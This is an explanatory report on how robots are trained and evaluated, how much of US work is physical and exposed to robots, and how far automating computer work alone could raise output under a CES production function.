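# How far AI's economic effects depend on robots, and how much faster robot research could change

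## Physical work and how robots are taught to do it

Robotics is the branch of engineering that builds machines able to sense their surroundings and act on them. AI supplies a growing share of the software in these machines, yet robots have improved much more slowly than the AI systems that work at a computer. Those systems can write, test and repair software with little help, but Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* said that a robot able to clean an ordinary suburban house still seemed years away. If AI could do nearly all the work that people now do at computers while robots lagged behind, how much of the economy changed would depend on how much production requires physical presence, how far abundant computer work can make up for a shortage of physical labor, and how long it takes to teach a robot something new.

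### Jobs, tasks and bodies

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. An estate agent writes listings, answers email and shows buyers around houses, and software may take over the listings long before any machine takes over the showings. The standard list of tasks for the United States is O*NET, a database sponsored by the Department of Labor that covers nearly a thousand occupations. Tasks are a better unit than occupations here because, as Epoch AI notes, automation rarely makes a whole occupation obsolete at once. It mostly expands the set of tasks that machines can do.

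Analysts typically score each task for how much AI could help with it and then average the scores. As Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, this assumes that automating one task doesn't affect how productive a worker is at the others. That assumption is almost certainly wrong for most jobs. For example, a teacher who no longer marks homework has more hours for pupils, and may teach better or worse in those hours than before.

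Computer work, which many economists call remote work, consists of the tasks that a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection. Physical work needs a body at a particular place. The line between them is not the line between brain and muscle. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, put all manual jobs on the physical side, but also surgery, live courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching, which demand a great deal of thought and still have to happen in person. Many jobs straddle the line:

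- **Surgery.** AI can help with triage, documentation and clinical decisions. Someone or something still has to operate, and the number of operations a hospital can perform limits what better decisions are worth.
- **Classroom teaching.** Lesson materials are computer work. Managing a room of children is physical work, and the pandemic gave some idea of its value: Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that US school districts with virtual learning did significantly worse.
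- **Plumbing with a phone adviser.** Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, imagine manual workers who carry phones with cameras and microphones while an AI system gives them advice in real time. For a plumber, much of the diagnosis would become computer work, and the hands under the sink would still be human.

AI can change physical work such as plumbing without any robot. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) includes the skilled trades among the occupations that AI tools could open to more people with suitable training. Whether work counts as physical also depends on the quality people will accept. A teacher can give a lesson by video, but it is worse for many pupils. Estimates of the physical share of the economy differ partly for this reason.

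### Fixed motions and general-purpose robots

Robots have done physical work in industry for decades. An engineer who installs a conventional factory robot plans its arm's path in advance, and that path stays correct because the production line delivers each part to the same point at the same angle. Even most of the autonomous robots now on job sites work in spaces that someone has mapped beforehand, such as warehouses, according to WHYY's *Why trade jobs like plumbing are safe from A.I*. Plumbers, by contrast, work in a different room on each job.

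A general-purpose robot would have to cope with that variety. According to *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), what is new in robotics is the promise of machines that generalize across tasks, objects and environments. Roboticists call it transfer when a robot succeeds with objects, places or tasks that were absent from its training. Transfer matters commercially because, as the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) points out, companies can already train a robot for one specific task with enormous effort, but conventional automation has already taken most of the tasks that would justify that effort. Many modern robots fall between single-task and general-purpose machines. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, the newsletter's reporter watched a Galbot robot take boxes off shelves and drop them into a chute, at about 40 seconds a box (Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast).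 Galbot had to train the robot on each new item the warehouse stocked.

People tend to misjudge which tasks are hard for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at checkers or on intelligence tests, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old were difficult or impossible to reproduce. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. One explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over many millions of years, so people do both without noticing the difficulty, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels like effort. The newsletter Second Thoughts adds the more practical explanation that language models could learn from much of the world's writing, but no comparable store of data exists for physical tasks.

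The paradox also holds within robotics. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person ever has. Yet Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics startup Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that "something as simple as picking up a Coke can" is very difficult. Handling objects is harder than running on a fixed track because a bag of chips, a pillow and a glass of water each respond differently to a grip, and the robot has to adjust.

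### One skill, step by step

Suppose a laboratory wants a robot to put a plate in a dish rack. The laboratory repeats a series of steps, called the development cycle, and different things take up the time in each step.

| Step | With the plate | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Record | A person steers the robot's arms through the movement, many times | Real machine |
| Train | A computer fits a control program to the recordings | Software |
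| Run | The robot tries without help | Real machine |
| Judge | A person or a program decides whether the plate is in the rack | Software, if sensor data can settle it |
| Reset | The plate goes back on the counter | Real machine, or a person's hands |
| Revise | Researchers, or lately AI agents, study the failures and change the data or the training | Software, until the change calls for new recordings |

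The examples that robots learn from usually come from teleoperation, a slow process in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer stores the camera images and the commands. For RT-2, an influential model that Google announced in 2023, workers teleoperated 13 robots for 17 months to gather just over 130,000 examples, according to Understanding AI's history of such models. That is about 10,000 examples per robot, or some 20 a day. A single skill needs far fewer examples, but recording them can still take hours. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, around eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. Each example took nearly three minutes, and a faster computer would not have shortened that time.

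Training produces a robot policy, a program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. In imitation learning, the computer adjusts the policy until its output for each recorded image comes close to the command the human operator gave at that moment. Most of the prominent policies today are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. RT-2 was the first model to be called a VLA. Google built it by taking a model that had already learned from text and pictures on the web and training it on recordings of people operating robots remotely. RT-2 output a string of numbers that included the gripper's target position, its rotation, and how far to open it. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the process repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task.

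Some of what the model learned from web data carried over to controlling the robot. When researchers told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it grabbed the can and moved it toward a photograph of her, although she appeared in none of the robot data. But its movements were clumsy. A robot should ideally receive about 50 instructions a second, and the smallest version of RT-2 produced about five. Newer VLAs address this by generating as many as 50 movements at once.

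A policy that imitates well on recorded images can still fail on the robot, because errors compound. If the gripper closes slightly off a plate's rim, the robot is in a situation that the recordings barely cover, so further mistakes become more likely. Results also vary between attempts with the starting position, the contact between surfaces and sensor noise. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore emphasizes that a single success shows only that the policy worked once. Estimating reliability takes many attempts. On the real-robot part of the *RoboDojo* benchmark (2026), which has a standardized reset procedure, 180 attempts took 202 minutes, or 67 seconds each, which is fast by the standards of the field.

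Someone has to **judge** whether the robot has done the task, such as whether a plate that leans against the rack counts as in the rack. Instructions for physical tasks usually don't specify this, whereas software projects often come with tests that check the result in seconds. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) reports that rigorous trials on real robots still rely on human raters. Models that interpret images can do some of the judging, but not very dependably. On a benchmark of robot failures that Li and colleagues describe, the best of thirteen models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

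Before a robot can repeat a task, the scene has to be reset. A programmer can restore yesterday's code with one command, but a person or robot has to move a plate back to the counter. Many benchmarks specify the exact starting position, and a person still sets it up before every attempt. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which tested policies on a group of low-cost robot arms working in parallel, resetting the scene was the main manual step. *R2S-Eval* (2026) found that operators' time rose roughly in proportion to the number of tasks and attempts, so resetting offers no obvious economy of scale. Some laboratories now have the robot reset the scene itself, which frees the person but takes time the robot could have spent on another attempt.

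A simulated experiment reported by Li and colleagues suggests how much easy resets help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote programs for simulated robots, using only information from the robots' sensors. It succeeded at 28% of the default tests when it could not reset the scene, and at 53% when it had unlimited resets and could return to a saved moment. In most of the successes with resets, it had started from a saved moment, which physical hardware doesn't allow, and so could retry the hard part without repeating the whole task.

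**Revise.** If the gripper keeps slipping on wet plates, the researchers can record more demonstrations with wet plates, change the training, or let the robot practise through reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to earn a higher score, or reward. Physical Intelligence used this method in late 2025 on robots that made coffee and folded laundry, sometimes unsupervised and sometimes with people stepping in when the robot made a mistake. Reinforcement learning can correct errors that remain after imitation. But training, which otherwise happens in software, then requires a real robot to attempt the task many times, with each attempt judged and the scene reset.

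### Moving steps off the robot

How much AI can speed up the cycle depends on how the time is split between software and robot work. Suppose one cycle takes ten days, with four spent on training and analysis and six on the robot. If AI cut the software time to zero, the cycle would still take six days, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would require shortening the robot work.

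The oldest way to cut them is simulation, in which researchers train or test the policy in a computed environment instead of on a real robot. A simulated kitchen resets instantly, and a computer can run thousands of copies at once. But simulations get friction, contact and motors slightly wrong, and a policy can come to depend on the errors. Li and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that learned to walk in simulation, using a reward written by a language model. The problem showed up only on the real robot, where the policy produced a forward speed of zero. A later version of the method, which varied quantities such as friction during training and added a safety instruction, worked on the real robot and reached 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for a design by human experts.

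*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. Three AI coding agents developed programs for pushing a T-shaped block into place. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed on real robots.

World models are a newer substitute. A simulation computes the scene from rules people wrote, while a world model has learned from recordings to predict, often as video, what the scene will look like after an action. Some policies contain a world model and use its predicted images to choose their next movements. A world model can also stand in for the robot at the run step. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model received the opening image and the sequence of movements for 90 sessions with each of six policies, and generated video of what would follow. GPT-5 then judged the videos, and the resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.98 with the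 real ones. That result is impressive, though six policies are a small sample. The model also received the movements ready-made, so the test is weaker evidence of how well a world model would work with a policy that has to choose each movement from predicted images, where small errors in the video could build up.

Laboratories can also get results sooner by buying more robots, though this doesn't reduce the total hours that the robots work. When Xiao and colleagues went from one robot to eight on the block-pushing task, the time to reach the target score fell from roughly five hours to two. The available robot-hours rose from five to sixteen, and each robot sat idle for more of the time.

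## How much of the economy is physical work, and how much of it robots can do

Estimates of how much US work is physical range from about 41% to 66%. They all use the O*NET database, so they differ mainly because of what the researchers counted and how strictly they defined computer work.

### Counting jobs, tasks, hours or wages

The best-known estimate dates from the start of the pandemic, when the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman studied how many Americans could keep working from home. They used O*NET's surveys of workers about their job conditions. If people in an occupation used email less than once a month on average, or if most of them worked outdoors every day, Dingel and Neiman counted the job as one that had to be done on site. Epoch AI reports that they concluded people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. Those jobs accounted for 46% of all wages, so on average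 they paid about 45% more than the rest.

Epoch AI later had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every task in the database as remote or not. The model labelled 34% of tasks as remote, which looks close to 37% but isn't really consistent with it. In only 13% of occupations were all five of the most important tasks remote, and looking at just the top three raised this to 18%. (If remote tasks were spread randomly across occupations, well under 1% would pass the five-task test, so computer tasks do cluster. Still, few occupations consist of nothing else.)

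Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that the pandemic lowered the standard for what counts as doable from home. For automation, it is more useful to ask whether someone who never leaves the computer could do the task about as well as it is done now. Dingel and Neiman's survey questions also describe a job's conditions more than its content, so they could easily miss one important task that has to be done in person.

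The strictness of the test matters just as much when researchers count the same thing. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) also used a language model to classify O*NET tasks, 17,951 of them. To identify tasks that AI could learn in software, it excluded those that irreducibly require a physical body. This excluded 40.7% of the tasks and left 59% on the computer side, compared with Epoch AI's 34%. Much of the gap probably consists of work that people do on site without using their hands much. Railroad conductors and chemical plant operators, for example, score high on the resulting index because much of their work is monitoring and control. That is reasonable for estimating what software could eventually do, but today's conductors still have to be on the train.

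Counting tasks has a further weakness, which is that O*NET lists about 20 of them per occupation regardless of how many people do the job. Dredge operators therefore get about as much weight as truck drivers. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Economic Reach*, get around this by weighting each task by the hours that Americans spend on it. They also split up compound tasks. "Diagnose and repair heating systems" becomes a diagnosis, which is computer work, and a repair, which isn't. Three language models then rated each of the 23,850 resulting items for the reasoning it demands, its physical difficulty, and how far rules restrict the use of AI. By physical difficulty, working hours divide as follows:

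| What the work requires | Share of US working hours |
|---|---|
| Nothing physical | 48.9% |
| Observing a place or moving through it, without handling objects | 14.8% |
| Handling objects in an orderly, predictable setting | 16.2% |
| Handling objects in a variable setting | 19.5% |
| Fast coordination, where a five-second pause would cause failure | 0.6% |

Physical work makes up 51% of working hours if walking around and looking at things counts, and 36% if it doesn't. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga think AI can already be used for much of the observing work through phones and cheap cameras, without robots.

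Their headline estimate is that 40.2% of hours are within AI's reach now, lower than the 48.9% in the top row. They start with the purely digital hours and remove tasks that need expert synthesis or original discovery, which leaves 44.7%. They then remove tasks that professional standards or the law restrict. They acknowledge that the cut for expert reasoning was debatable in March 2026, and it looks too cautious now. A task counts as within reach if AI could at least halve the time a person spends on it. The person may still have to do the rest, so 40.2% is not the share of work AI could take over.

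The most recent estimate comes from Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), in which Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff assessed about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) gives the split as 46% of working hours physical and 54% cognitive or interpersonal. The share of work that requires physical presence is probably a little higher than 46%, because some interpersonal work, such as classroom teaching, needs a person in the room.

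| Estimate | Unit | Computer or other non-physical work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs | 37% | 63% |
| Dingel and Neiman | Wages | 46% | 54% |
| Epoch AI | Tasks | 34% | 66% |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Tasks | 59% | 41% |
| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | Hours | 49% | 51% |
| Anthropic | Hours | 54% | 46% |

Wages are the best of these units for a question about output. Employers generally pay more for an hour that adds more to production, so the share of wages paid for physical work roughly measures how much of today's output depends on it. Hours are second best, because an hour of surgery counts the same as an hour of dishwashing. Task counts are the worst, though Epoch AI used its 34% task count as the share of computer work when it estimated that automating remote work could raise output from twofold to more than tenfold.

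None of these estimates both counts tasks rather than whole jobs and weights them by wages. As a rough guess, if an hour of computer work pays 45% more than an hour of physical work, the same gap as between Dingel and Neiman's two groups of jobs, then a physical share of 46% to 51% of hours is about 37% to 42% of wages. The pay gap between tasks could be larger or smaller than the gap between jobs, but around 40% seems more defensible than 66%.

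### Where general-purpose robots could matter

The share of work that is physical is only an upper limit on the share robots could take over. Two research groups have tried to work out which physical jobs robots affect most, but they asked rather different questions.

In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sebastian Sartor, Robert Seamans and Neil Thompson examined which work robots could affect if they eventually generalize as developers hope. From 78 documents about robotics, they listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, moving over terrain and sensing by touch. O*NET describes each occupation by 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity and depth perception. A language model rated how closely each capability relates to each ability, from 0 to 4. It rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times, taking the viewpoint of a robotics engineer in some runs and of an occupational therapist,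 an industrial engineer or a safety inspector in others.

The researchers averaged the ratings for each pair and divided by four, so that every pair had a score between 0 and 1. Adding up an ability's 16 scores gives its total relatedness to robotics, $R_a$. The raw exposure of occupation $o$ is then a weighted average over its abilities:

$$E_o = \frac{\sum_a R_a \, w_{oa}}{\sum_a w_{oa}}$$

The weight $w_{oa}$ is the ability's importance in the occupation multiplied by the level of that ability the job requires. The researchers then rescaled the results so that the average occupation scores 0 and each unit is one standard deviation.

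Pile-driver operators came first among the 774 occupations, and university teachers of foreign languages came last. The top 20 also includes sewing machine operators, truck drivers, crane operators and tree trimmers. More surprisingly, airline pilots came 14th, partly because of how the formula works. $R_a$ is a sum over all 16 capabilities, so an ability related to many of them counts for more than one that is central to only a few. Spatial orientation scores 11.75 out of 16 and finger dexterity just 4.51, even though dexterity is much closer to what robots currently do badly. This probably raises the ranking of jobs in which people steer large machines.

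Exposure to robots is higher in occupations that pay less. It averages 0.23 standard deviations above the mean in the lowest-paid group of occupations and 0.65 below it in the highest-paid group. Exposure is also higher in occupations that require less education, and this link is stronger (a rank correlation of −0.71, against −0.42 for wages). Exposure to language models shows the opposite pattern. Ranking 22 broad job families by each kind of exposure produces almost exactly reversed orders, with construction at one end and computing at the other.

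Sartor and his co-authors call their measure an upper bound because they told the language model to assume that the robot has the capability in question and to ignore cost, reliability and regulation. The method also treats capabilities separately, so it can't represent a task that needs several at once, such as replacing a pipe under a sink. They say the scores work only as a ranking. A score of 1.1 puts construction well above average but doesn't measure what fraction of construction work a robot could do.

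### What robots have already shown they can do

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff's study for Anthropic does give fractions. They scored each physical task against already demonstrated robots, using Anthropic's model Claude for some of the judgments, according to Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*. The scale runs from 0, where no robot can do the task, to 3, where a robot can do it in an unpredictable place. The settings in between include a factory line designed for the robot and a reasonably orderly site such as a warehouse, according to 최 (2026) in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*.

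By this measure current robots can do 74% of physical work, or 34% of all US working hours. About 50% of physical work is possible for them only in a setting built around the machine, so around two thirds of what they can do depends on employers rebuilding the workplace first. Robots could do the other 24% or so, about 11% of all working hours, in a warehouse or somewhere less controlled. Cost is a much tighter limit, as Anthropic found that robots can currently compete with people on cost in only 0.3% of job tasks.

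Taxi drivers have the highest score, 2.2 out of 3, among occupations with at least 20,000 workers. Most of the others in the top ten also drive or operate vehicles, including farm machinery, forklifts and road pavers, but the list also includes refuse collectors and recycling workers. The setting also affects how hard a task is for a robot. Dagens PS points out that stocking a shop shelf can be harder than warehouse work, although both consist largely of moving goods.

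Both studies put driving and machine operation near the top, and both find that exposed workers earn less. In Anthropic's data, workers in exposed jobs earn an average of $22.88 an hour, compared with $52.97 for those in unexposed jobs, according to El Español. The studies disagree about repair. Installation and repair is among the most exposed job families in the ranking by Sartor and his co-authors, almost one standard deviation above the average, but Anthropic lists general repair among the jobs where today's robots can do little even under highly controlled conditions. This is probably because repair draws on many of the abilities that robotics researchers are working on, but very little of that research has yet produced a machine that can do repairs. If transfer improved a lot, repair is one area where a large change could follow.

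Anthropic estimates that about 80% of job tasks, by working time, are exposed to language models or robots. In transport and logistics, less than 15% of the work is exposed to language models, and including robots raises the share to about 90%. The remaining fifth of tasks across the economy are either highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots lack.

### Readiness, speed and transfer

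Anthropic's index can count a task as doable on the basis of a demonstration, but an employer needs a machine that works nearly every time. Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence on this for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works* (February 2026). They looked for the best robot at each of 14 specific tasks and gave each task one of five grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Example | State in February 2026 |
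|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments | Assembling IKEA furniture | A robot positioned planks; a person did the screwing |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have single skills, under severe constraints | Cleaning a kitchen | Robots could load a dishwasher or wipe a counter; none had done the whole job |
| Validated in the lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Folding laundry | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
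| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area | Delivering food | Wheeled robots and drones served small zones in a handful of cities |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven value | Picking up items of varying weight and fragility | Robots worked in real warehouses with over 99% reliability |

Half of the 14 tasks fell into the lowest two grades. The three navigation tasks were all at the pilot stage or beyond, but only one of the eleven handling tasks had reached production. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference to how much error each kind of task allows. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

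This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that robots can do three quarters of physical work. Cable insertion suggests how both can be right. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. That counts as a task robots can do in an index that accepts purpose-built settings. Rivière and Denain instead asked whether a robot could connect the cables inside an ordinary PC case, where space is tight and it is hard to see. No robot had tried the full job, so they gave it the second-lowest grade. Their stricter test is probably a better guide to how output could change over a few years outside factories and warehouses, because few homes, hospitals or building sites will be rebuilt to suit robots.

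Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, though some fell outside that range. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows items, works at close to human speed, while Physical Intelligence's robot took about 20 times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt. Long hours make up for some of their slowness. A robot that runs 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of human work, close to a normal shift, but at a tenth of human speed it does only two. In a home the delay often doesn't matter, since the owner can be out while the robot folds the laundry.

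Rivière and Denain consider transfer a much bigger obstacle than speed. In most demonstrations, the robot has trained on one task in one place, often with the same objects. Physical Intelligence's robot, for instance, could unlock a lockbox and a door with a key. But it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks. This is tolerable in a warehouse, where managers control what the robot encounters, but a household robot would be close to useless if it needed retraining whenever its owner bought new pans.

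The best evidence that robots can transfer skills to new settings came from laundry and tidying. One Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. Another, trained on data from about 104 homes, could put things away and make beds in new ones, though it often failed on the first try. These results don't cover harder kinds of variation, such as a nearly full dishwasher or food dried onto a plate.

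### Progress since the review

Some gaps have since narrowed. In February, no robot had shown that it could close a trash bag. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 has now tied one in 44% of attempts, according to figures in eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*. With the same five-fingered hand, it succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in. With simpler grippers, it succeeded in 74% of attempts at general picking and placing. These results are a large advance for research but remain far below the 99% that warehouses get on easier tasks.

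General-purpose models have also become surprisingly good at robot control. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the past year in which OpenAI's Astra outperformed the best specialized vision-language-action models at handling objects. In the paper's own simulated household scenarios, however, Claude models often failed to understand their surroundings.

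Average success rates on household tasks depend heavily on which tasks are chosen and how much practice the robot got, so they are less informative than they look. Citing Stanford's AI Index, Ticong (2026) reported in April in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* that robots failed about 88% of household tasks. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on a set of challenge tasks that included using a key, after the company collected less than nine hours of data for most of the tasks.

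The roboticist Benjie Holson, who designed that challenge, had expected it to last longer. He chose tasks such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter because he assumed they would require a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence did them with cameras alone and more demonstrations, and Holson said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that the challenge had "wildly underestimated" such systems. Forecasts have more often been too optimistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recount, for example, that a Wall Street analyst said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away.

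Anthropic estimates that, historically, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do the year before. At that rate, it would take about 34 years to halve the 26% of physical work that robots still can't do. But most of that history predates robots that learn from large and varied datasets, so it is weak evidence about the next decade. The estimate also measures only whether a robot can do a task at all. It wouldn't change if a robot became able to do a task in an ordinary kitchen that robots could previously do only in a purpose-built cell, even though that would be a great deal of progress.

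## What automating computer work alone would add to output

If AI did all computer work for almost nothing while robots stayed as they are, output would rise. The size of the increase would depend mostly on how easily extra computer work can make up for scarce physical work, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If this number is below 1, the scarcity of physical work puts a ceiling on output, however much computer work AI does. Nobody has measured the elasticity well for these two kinds of work, and proposed values fall on both sides of 1.

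### The production function and its ceiling

A production function is a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Epoch AI's analysis, by Matthew Barnett, uses a standard one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y = A\left[\alpha R^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

$Y$ is total output, $R$ is the amount of computer (or remote) work, $N$ is the amount of physical work, and $A$ is a multiplier for the general level of technology. If $R$ and $N$ are both set to 1 today, $\alpha$ is the share of income that computer work currently earns. The exponent $\rho$ determines $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution. If computer work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, firms use about $\sigma$% more of it relative to physical work.

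When $\sigma$ is below 1, the two kinds of work are complements, and the one that gets cheaper earns a shrinking share of income. Barnett's example is farming, which became much more productive and now makes up only 1–2% of the US economy. When $\sigma$ is above 1, they are substitutes, and the one that gets cheaper earns a growing share, as textiles did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution.

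To find the ceiling, set $A$, $R$ and $N$ to 1, so that output today is also 1, and then let $R$ grow while $N$ stays fixed. If $\sigma$ is below 1, $\rho$ is negative, so $R^{\rho}$ shrinks toward zero as $R$ grows. (At $\sigma = 0.5$, for instance, $\rho$ is −1 and $R^{\rho}$ is just $1/R$.) The first term in the brackets vanishes, and output approaches

$$Y_{\max} = (1-\alpha)^{1/\rho} = (1-\alpha)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

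At $\sigma = 1$ the function becomes $R^{\alpha}N^{1-\alpha}$, so output has no ceiling but grows slowly. With $\alpha = 0.34$, doubling computer work adds about 27% to output. When $\sigma$ is above 1, $\rho$ is positive and $R^{\rho}$ grows without limit, so output again has no ceiling.

The table gives output as a multiple of today's, with the amount of physical work held fixed. The first three columns of results use Barnett's $\alpha$ of 0.34. The last uses 0.60, which is closer to the share of wages that computer work probably earns.

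| σ | 100 times the computer work | 1,000 times | Unlimited | Unlimited, α = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.52 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 39 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 10.5 | No ceiling | No ceiling |
| 4 | 26 | 241 | No ceiling | No ceiling |
| 10 | 31 | 303 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The ceiling on output depends more on $\sigma$ than on the share $\alpha$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, raising $\alpha$ from 0.34 to 0.60 lifts the ceiling from 1.5 to 2.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.34, raising $\sigma$ from 0.2 to 0.8 lifts it from 1.1 to 5.3, and once $\sigma$ reaches 1 there is no ceiling. The share does become very important as $\sigma$ gets close to 1, though the 39 in the table is somewhat misleading because output approaches it so slowly. Even a hundredfold increase in computer work would multiply output by only about 8.

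The calculation so far assumes that nobody changes jobs. Barnett assumes that about half of the people whose computer work AI takes over move to physical work. If 34% of workers do computer work and half of them move, the physical workforce grows from 66% to 83% of the total, an increase of about 26%. The ceiling is proportional to $N$, so at $\sigma = 0.5$ it rises from 1.52 to about 1.9. This optimistically treats a former accountant as just as productive on a building site as the people already there.

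### The case for easy substitution

Barnett considers a pessimistic scenario, with $\sigma$ at 0.5, and an optimistic one, with $\sigma$ at 10. In both, AI multiplies the amount of computer work by 100 to 1,000, which would take tens of billions of digital workers. He estimates that running ten billion of them nonstop would take the equivalent of roughly 250 million Nvidia H100 chips. US output about doubles in the pessimistic scenario and grows more than tenfold in the optimistic one. If this happened over a decade, output would grow by more than 7% a year in the first case and more than 25% a year in the second. Barnett thinks the optimistic scenario is more likely.

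At $\sigma = 10$, the formula gives a 31-fold to 303-fold increase in output, so "more than tenfold" understates the effect. Output can rise tenfold at a much lower elasticity. At $\sigma = 1$, a thousandfold increase in computer work is enough. What matters most is therefore whether $\sigma$ is clearly below 1, and how far below, when computer work expands this much.

Barnett's main evidence comes from the pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet real GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Millions of people stopped working in the same months, which could account for much of that fall. He argues that GDP should have fallen far more if physical and computer work were strong complements. Fitting the production function to US data since 2008 gave him a $\sigma$ of 12.9, though he warns against taking the exact number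 seriously.

I̶t is doubtful that this measures the right thing.

Moving a task from an office to a home doesn't replace physical work with computer work, because an accountant at home is still doing accounting. The switch to working from home therefore provides little evidence on whether extra accountants could have made up for missing cooks and nurses, which is the kind of substitution $\sigma$ measures. Telehealth comes closer, since video calls did replace clinic visits, but the care may have been worse in ways that GDP doesn't capture, as Barnett acknowledges. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds two reasons why the estimate is probably too high. The tasks that went remote were those best suited to it, and large government stimulus was holding up output at the same time.

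Barnett offers another possible reading of the pandemic, in which output held up because a very large share of work could already be done from home, and people went to the office only for a small gain in productivity. An estimate cited by Kording and Marinescu, that 60% of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic, is consistent with this reading. Barnett argues that it hardly matters which reading is right, because a larger share of computer work also means more for AI to automate. Under the formula, however, it appears to matter a lot. With $\alpha$ at 0.60 and $\sigma$ at 0.5, output can reach at most 2.5 times today's level. For that maximum to be ten times today's level at the same elasticity, computer work would have to earn 90% of all income.

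His second piece of evidence is the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labor. He cites a meta-analysis of 682 estimates from 72 studies. Most of the estimates fall between 1 and 3, but correcting for publication bias suggests a true value of about 4. The published version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024), puts the corrected mean at 4, with a lower bound of 2. It explains that the studies estimate the inverse of the elasticity and that publication bias exaggerates this inverse, which makes the elasticity look too low.

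However, Havranek, Irsova and the same two colleagues had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in a working paper, *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*. It used 729 estimates from 76 studies and put the corrected US figure at 0.6 to 0.9. The published result deserves more weight, but estimates that can move from one side of 1 to the other depending on the correction are a weak basis for a tenfold forecast. The split between skilled and unskilled labor is also a rough proxy for the split between computer work and physical work. Surgeons are highly skilled and do physical work, while many call-center workers have no degree and do everything through a computer.

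An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between computer and physical work is a reasonable low scenario, but the true value could be lower. Barnett treats 0.5 as about the worst case because economists often use a value around that for food and other goods, and other goods are poor substitutes for food. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* traces the food number to a study of inflation targeting in developing countries, where a range of 0.34 to 0.6 seems to have been chosen mostly by intuition. Studies of how industries substitute among the inputs they buy from one another often find values much closer to zero.

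### Why a high elasticity might not last

Even a correct estimate of today's $\sigma$ might not hold after a thousandfold change. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* illustrates this with an economy of two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers. Both use computer work and physical work, and neither can easily replace one with the other, but customers readily switch between accounting and bricklaying. At first, cheaper computer work lowers the price of accounting and customers buy more of it, so computer work appears to substitute very easily for physical work in the economy as a whole. As computer work keeps getting cheaper, physical work makes up more and more of both firms' costs. Further drops in the price of computer work then barely change what either firm charges, and the overall elasticity falls toward the low value inside the firms.

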